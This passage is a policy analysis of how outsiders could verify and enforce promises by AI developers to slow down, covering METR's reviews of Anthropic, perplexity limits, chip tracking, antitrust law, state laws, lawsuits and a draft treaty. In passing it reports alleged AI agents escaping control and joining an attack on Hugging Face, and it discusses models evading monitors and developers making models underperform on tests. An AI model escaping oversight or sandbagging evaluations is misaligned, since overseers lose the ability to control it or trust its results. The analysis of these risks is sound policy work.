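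On 20 October, METR published its review of these claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers started before the new access arrangement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

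The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement. If the models were safe mostly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the agreement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Access also matters, since someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report, so METR was checking the company against a standard that the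 company can change.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outside scientists therefore cannot judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

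Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, she said that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wanted evaluators to gather new evidence and publish enough of it for outside scientists to form their own views. This would also show which evaluators were too friendly and let rival companies learn safety methods from one another, since sharing details privately is difficult.

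The November assessment fell well short of her standard. But Anthropic's excuse is hard to dismiss, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would also show competitors how to speed up theirs, and publishing everything could make the race faster. An easy improvement would be to give a second evaluator the same access, so that it could check METR's interpretation without revealing the secrets to anyone else.

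The reviews also came slowly. METR published its findings on the July models in October and November, by which time Anthropic had newer ones. A three-month review cannot help check a two-week pause. Evaluators with permanent access could work faster, but six people cannot watch everything in a company of this size.

### A shared limit on perplexity

Developers could check each other more easily if they agreed on a single measure of how advanced a model is. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, so developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts.

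A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options.

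OpenAI published the losses of its own models for the first time. The table converts some of the figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) listed, assuming natural logarithms:

| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

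Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they understand their models' behaviour and can monitor it better. He also wants them to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. He did not suggest where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). When Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later, they named no one to check compliance and proposed no consequence for breaking the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

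There may not be much time to settle these details. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months instead of nearly three years. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured all the models on a small set of text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, though thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted that it explained the trend.

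Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set out the drawbacks of a limit on loss alone.

Companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln(p) adds up to 100 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 125, the models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. This difference has nothing to do with ability, yet it is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, and an independent evaluator could test every model on the same secret text, but a company that trained on more text of that kind would still have an advantage.

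Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. Faisal reports Kaplan's best example, which compares three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, about 0.876, and scores 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable.

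A limit might even make development less safe. Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve pretraining would rely on smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The concern seems realistic, since reinforcement learning was the stage that OpenAI paused in August.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So a cap might at best roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for one rule. Ivanov warned that the result might not apply to the leading companies, and developers under a cap would presumably put more effort into whatever it didn't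 limit.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. They also rely mostly on models built when pretraining was improving slowly. Pretraining is now improving fast again, so a limit on loss would probably hold back more progress today than it would have in 2024.

Kaplan would combine a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more of the danger, but a developer close to a limit on test scores has a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. Faking a poor prediction of secret text is probably harder without leaving traces, so using both kinds of measurement seems better than choosing one. All of them require access to unreleased models, and Kaplan suggests that embedded auditors should confirm the figures.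 So far the two companies have only published their own.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

An American non-profit working inside an American company is unlikely to reassure officials in Beijing. Governments that distrust each other would want evidence they could gather themselves, and the main physical evidence of training is the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the US and China would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor what the chips do. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24.

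Tracking new chips is the verification method closest to being ready. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could require them to record every sale. Finding chips already sold is harder, especially smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, spying, measurements of electricity use and surprise inspections. These methods use existing technology, though many would need political permission.

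Large training runs are harder to hide than small ones. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days, in a building that would be difficult to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would need only 1,000 chips for about 29 days and a little over a megawatt of power, which many ordinary industrial sites use.

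According to Faisal, Anthropic revealed in early December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than a tenth of the 10^27 limit in Forethought's draft treaty, so its approval rule would not have applied to those models. The stricter limit of 10^24 could still cover runs of this size, but inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments introduced it immediately. They also warned that better training methods could weaken it, which seems to be happening already, judging by Anthropic's figures.

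Inspectors could visit declared data centres as soon as governments let them in, much as they have visited nuclear sites. They could count chips, check serial numbers and read electricity meters. They could not easily tell what the chips had been doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Pretraining usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so network traffic gives some indication. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Network traffic therefore becomes less useful as evidence as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

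A stronger check would be for each data centre to keep a sealed record of its work, so that inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces. If 5% of the pieces were false, rerunning 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The inspectors would need equipment that both governments trusted and that did not leak the company's code or model. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Even if the records were perfect, inspectors could not use them to detect undeclared chips. Of the methods that states would need, confirming how chips were used is the furthest from ready.

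### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no meter would detect. About six people who knew OpenAI's safety team revealed to Fortune that the company had not delivered the computing power it promised the team. Scher and colleagues also rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their ban on some kinds of AI research, since a researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any chips.

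Employees who speak up can lose money. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after an outcry. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of SB 53. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

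These whistleblower protections are less suited to some broken promises, such as a promise to slow down. They cover staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, which may leave out the engineer who schedules training runs. If a company promises to wait six weeks but starts after three, the employee who notices may also be unable to point to a specific danger or broken law. To help outsiders check a slowdown, the protections would have to cover all staff and include reports that the company had misled the public about its pace.

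Reporting violations is harder across borders. An engineer in China or the US who told foreign inspectors about a secret project might be prosecuted for spying. A treaty could require both governments to allow such reports, but few engineers would want to be the first to trust their government to comply.

### Which promises outsiders can check today

By December 2026, how much outsiders could check depended mostly on whether a promise concerned products or research:

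| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework or hold back a product | Yes, anyone can |
| To protect a released model against misuse | Largely, by attacking the safeguards |
| To monitor models inside the company | At Anthropic, partly, through METR |
| To delay a training run | Only with access to schedules and computing records |
| To keep a new model out of AI research for a time | Only with access to internal logs |
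| To stay within a limit on loss | Not independently, since companies report their own figures |
| To slow down if foreign rivals do | No, because no system confirms what those rivals are doing |

Anthropic's six-week delay is near the middle of this range. METR's team is well placed to establish whether the delay happened, and its terms allow it to publish the answer. If a company without embedded evaluators announced the same delay, outsiders wouldn't know whether to believe it. The White House Accord's call for independent audits could narrow that difference between companies, but it has no deadline.

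Anthropic offered in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Within the United States, evaluators embedded at every frontier developer could verify a slowdown, perhaps within months, if the companies let them see computing records and publish their findings. Anthropic still has no way to verify a slowdown by Chinese rivals, and Chinese developers are no better able to check American ones.

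## Could national law or industry rules bind developers without a treaty?

Embedded evaluators might be able to confirm that every American company had slowed down, but antitrust law may bar the companies from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Federal officials can enforce it, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Rivals can legally delay their models if each decides to do so independently.

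Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to it. Safety is an awkward defence under this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would need to make much the same claim to defend an agreement on safety grounds.

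Antitrust authorities have also pursued companies for agreeing to innovate more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A judge might well distinguish an AI pause from these cases because it would hold back technology that might endanger the public rather than technology that would protect it. But few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

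*Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, recognised the problem. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and notifies its rivals, which pause similar work. The developers study the danger, add precautions and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The notification is risky in itself, because it tells competitors what an unreleased product can do. The rest of the risk depends on which version of the scheme the developers choose:

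| Version | Who could enforce a pause | Antitrust risk | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nobody | Low, if each company really decides alone | Foreign developers can ignore it |
| Agreement among developers | The other signatories, if it is a contract | High | Only on foreign companies that sign |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, through its contracts | Considerable, since rivals still agree to stop together | Only on the auditor's foreign clients |
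| Legal requirement | A regulator | Low, since the government imposes the pause | Depends on the law, but weak for models kept at home |

### The request for an exemption

Nine days after Amodei published his September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over the supposed slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says AI users in Florida and California allege that the companies restrained competition by publicly agreeing to pace the frontier. The claim looks weak on the public facts, because Musk and Hassabis had promised nothing specific and the companies kept releasing stronger models. But even a weak suit costs money to defend, and it gives lawyers a reason to tell executives not to discuss pace with their rivals at all.

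The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that established companies want to keep new competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had already made a similar criticism, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson called this his personal opinion and said that Trump would set federal AI policy. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates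 Risk*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed antitrust specialists whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection. The most common answer was that Congress should not write an exemption but that agency guidance would help. One respondent pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting antitrust officials trade competition against safety at all, since they have no expertise in safety. A third thought the developers' behaviour had already shown the need for regulation in advance.

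Several respondents suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure companies that the department had no current intention to challenge them, but a subscriber could still sue. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about shared tests and security standards. A 1993 statute, for example, already limits the damages that registered research ventures can face. A joint limit on how fast companies may improve their products is much harder to fit into these routes.

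Even a full antitrust exemption would only permit an agreement. Any company could refuse to join, and the exemption would not restrain developers in China. A law that sets the pace of development would avoid the antitrust problem and could bind a company that doesn't want to slow down.

### Safety frameworks with legal force

Existing laws turn some of the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties, but they don't set the pace of AI development. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026.

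| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest rules | Trained with over 10^26 operations | The same | Presumed to include those over 10^25 operations |
| Developers covered | Mainly those with annual revenue over $500 million | The same | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market |
| Core duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | Assess and reduce serious risks |
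| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission |

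Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, protects model weights, and manages the risks of using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. The rules on internal use are important because the main danger of recursive self-improvement arises before release. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

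SB 53 makes a company keep its current promises, which has some value, but the company still writes the framework and can weaken it. After a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer has promised to pause when its AI doubles the speed of research, and in March its AI does so. If the developer carries on without changing its framework, it breaks the law. If it first raises the threshold to a tripling, it can legally carry on and publish its justification in April. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and SB 53 would not have prevented that.

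The first public dispute over SB 53 was about what a company had promised. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that it had complied with the law and that the framework's language was ambiguous. The state would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised is therefore also a legal defence, so SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep it.

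The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic reported revenue of $11.5 billion a quarter before its listing. At that rate it would take in $1 million in about 11 minutes and $46 billion in a year, so the European maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Bad publicity might hurt an American developer more than California's fine would, but a company about to overtake its rivals could easily decide to accept either.

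The computing thresholds could also become outdated as training methods improve. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, but this doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. A developer that had ever trained a larger model would still need a framework. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, so legislators can fix this if they act quickly enough. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it for coverage.

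The AI Act is also stronger because its duty to reduce serious risks comes from the law itself, so a company cannot remove it by rewriting its framework. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework with defined levels of acceptable risk, and commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

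The EU AI Act covers anyone who supplies the European market, including American and Chinese companies. But a Chinese developer could avoid it by staying out of Europe, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 does cover internal use, but California would struggle to enforce it against a laboratory with no business or assets in the United States. None of the three laws limits how quickly a developer may train its next model.

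### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation that would set such limits. Amodei calls it an early outline and bases it on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Evaluators must be embedded inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
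5. The law must help pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

The first principle builds on laws like SB 53, and the third would require all developers to have an arrangement like Anthropic's with METR. The testing principle continues Amodei's June proposal, in which he wanted qualified third parties to test for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, so that officials could not block a model because they disliked its developer. This is a real risk when a regulator can take a product worth billions of dollars off sale.

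The last two principles go furthest beyond existing law. He has suggested a waiting period before a developer uses a new model for AI research, which would delay the step that most worries him. Anthropic would not lose customers to domestic rivals by complying, since the rule would apply equally to them. But regulators would need the companies' internal logs to enforce the wait, and Chinese developers could still use the time to catch up.

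He had been slower to ask for binding rules in earlier years. He said in June that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. The argument was reasonable, and the laws have produced useful information. But waiting means Congress now has to write much harder rules while AI is advancing much faster.

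Congress has spent much of its effort on AI debating whether to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, so state rules may not be able to sustain a long slowdown. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most advanced models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part. Senator Sanders has pushed for an outright pause. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

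### Suing over safety claims

A state can sometimes enforce a developer's commitments without an AI law. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026)). The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (something that harms the community at large). These laws are much older than frontier AI.

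California's complaint centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which the state says lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

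These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to some of them. But if the state wins, companies will face legal risk for how they publicly describe their safety work, even when no law required them to publish those descriptions. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. An injunction might slow the company more than a fine, since penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation and the total depends on how the court counts violations.

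The investigation has also shown how hard it is to get evidence from an unwilling company. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A court can order a company to hand over more, a power that no signatory of a voluntary pledge has.

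Fortune (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that the product was safe. Both suits concern statements about how safe OpenAI's products or practices already were. A promise to slow down next year is harder to enforce this way, because a company can say that it meant the promise and that circumstances changed. A court can test a company's claim that it has paused a training run, but it mostly can't test a statement such as "We expect to pause if others do."

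Lawsuits like these could therefore make developers more honest without restraining them much. They may even lead companies to promise less, since a developer that describes no safeguards cannot misdescribe them. SB 53 limits how far large developers can do this, because it requires them to publish a framework. A state attorney general also has little power over a foreign company with no customers or property in the state.

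### Contracts that wait for every signature

Developers could also try to bind themselves, for example with a contract to slow down that takes effect only after every named rival has signed. In the earlier assurance game, two developers each receive 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race. A developer in this game loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts its rival. If the rival signs too, the developer gets 4. If the rival refuses, the contract never takes effect, both race, and the developer gets 2, the same as if it had not signed.

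The contract can help even when racing against a careful rival is worth 5, the case in which trust didn't help. A developer that refuses to sign won't have a careful rival to exploit, because the rival isn't bound either. Once both have signed, though, either could gain an extra 1 by cheating. If a cheater has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must be worth more than 2 to deter it. A real company might gain far more than that from a lead in self-improving AI, possibly more than it could pay in damages. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish rather than compensate. And they won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so the developers would need the government's help before they could safely sign one.

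Waiting for every signature also gives each company a veto. If six American companies each independently had a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all six would sign would be about 53%. Adding four Chinese developers, each with a 50% chance of signing, would cut it to about 3%. A contract could instead take effect once most of the industry had signed, but the signatories would then have to accept some competition from companies that had not. Some American states have a similar agreement to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect once states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. The first state joined in 2007, and the agreement has still not taken effect.

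### Companies built to resist investors

Some developers have tried to protect their safety decisions from shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection when they turn down profitable work. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and shareholders are the least likely to object when directors favor profit. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gained the power to choose most of its board. However, the original rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change that arrangement without the trustees' consent.

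OpenAI's history shows how hard such powers are to use. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees, many of whom held shares that were about to become very valuable, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had clear legal authority over the company but could not make the staff stay, and a frontier developer is worth little without its staff.

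When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that on safety and security matters the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This gives the attorney general some basis for intervening if the directors put profit first on those matters. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and directors who think a careless rival is close behind could sincerely conclude that it requires them to hurry. A company's structure can reduce pressure from investors, but it doesn't constrain rivals at home or abroad.

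### What made self-regulation work elsewhere

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US commercial nuclear operator belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the other companies' chief executives, so executives whose plants are badly run are embarrassed in front of their peers. The industry's insurer has also used the grades to set premiums.

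INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In 1987 the commission shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. After the shutdown, INPO sent a scathing assessment to the company's board and helped force out its top executives. INPO already had the evidence from peer inspections, but the company acted on it only after the regulator's order. Nuclear plants have since become much more reliable, though nobody can cleanly separate INPO's contribution from that of stricter regulation.

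The chemical industry's programme began in a similar way. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and the environment, and required every member to commit to it. In its early years, though, the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that failed to comply.

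*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. It used data on the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, covering well over a thousand companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for the fact that companies had chosen whether to join.

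Chemical companies that polluted more than expected for their industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the improvements to others. Membership was not random, so some unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found in 2013 that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but in a separate study that year they found that members had fewer accidents. Companies seem to have put more effort into preventing accidents, which could turn the public against the whole industry and perhaps destroy a company's own plant, than into reducing pollution.

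Both industries had a frightening disaster and a shared reputation, so those alone can't explain the difference between them. INPO also had expert inspectors, executives who saw each other's grades, an insurer that charged more for bad grades, and a regulator that could shut a plant. Among AI companies, Anthropic has the beginnings of expert inspection. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI companies, and the White House Accord's audits carry no penalty.

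INPO had two other advantages that AI companies would find harder to copy. Most of its early members were utilities with local monopolies, so they could share advice on running reactors without losing customers to each other. Safety also increased their revenue, because a well-run plant shuts down less often and sells more electricity. An AI industry body might do well where its members' interests align in a similar way, such as in preventing models from escaping during tests, since an escape at one company damages all of them. But a developer that delays its next model loses sales to competitors, including those abroad that never joined.

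## Would a binding international agreement be more reliable?

A treaty could cover foreign developers that national law cannot. Its supporters think this is essential because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. They write that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

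According to a 2025 estimate, if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country's developers might catch up in a couple of years. A single company's pause would gain less time than either, because its domestic rivals are closer behind it.

Racing may also be against the leading country's interests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the US could be overtaken, provoke a war, or win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. A treaty that made both sides declare their chips would remove some of that uncertainty.

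A common objection to an American moratorium is that it would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, makes this objection and points to the Chinese company Alibaba, which has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China, provided that someone can verify compliance.

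### Campaigns for a treaty

Campaigners have been drafting and demanding such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), launched at the UN, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached that agreement.

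*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Groups as different as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, back the declaration. It doesn't specify a treaty, but a ban in one country would not stop development elsewhere.

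The Team Human campaign, launched in 2026 and led by online video makers such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, asks for an international agreement. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* demands that governments track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and that the US, China and other major nations agree on a "speed limit", with a watchdog like the IAEA to verify it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, plans to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

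The campaign says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but many people subscribe to several channels, and perhaps few of them will sign anything. It also cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Support might fall once voters learned what they would give up under a pause. Still, a government would probably not lose votes by opening negotiations.

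Governments have shown less interest. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The UN Secretary-General was enthusiastic at first, but the Global Digital Compact that member states adopted in 2024 did not mention an agency. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to follow these rules:

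| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer operations | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored data centres |
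| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

The upper limit on training compute in Scher and colleagues' treaty is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under their treaty, people could keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

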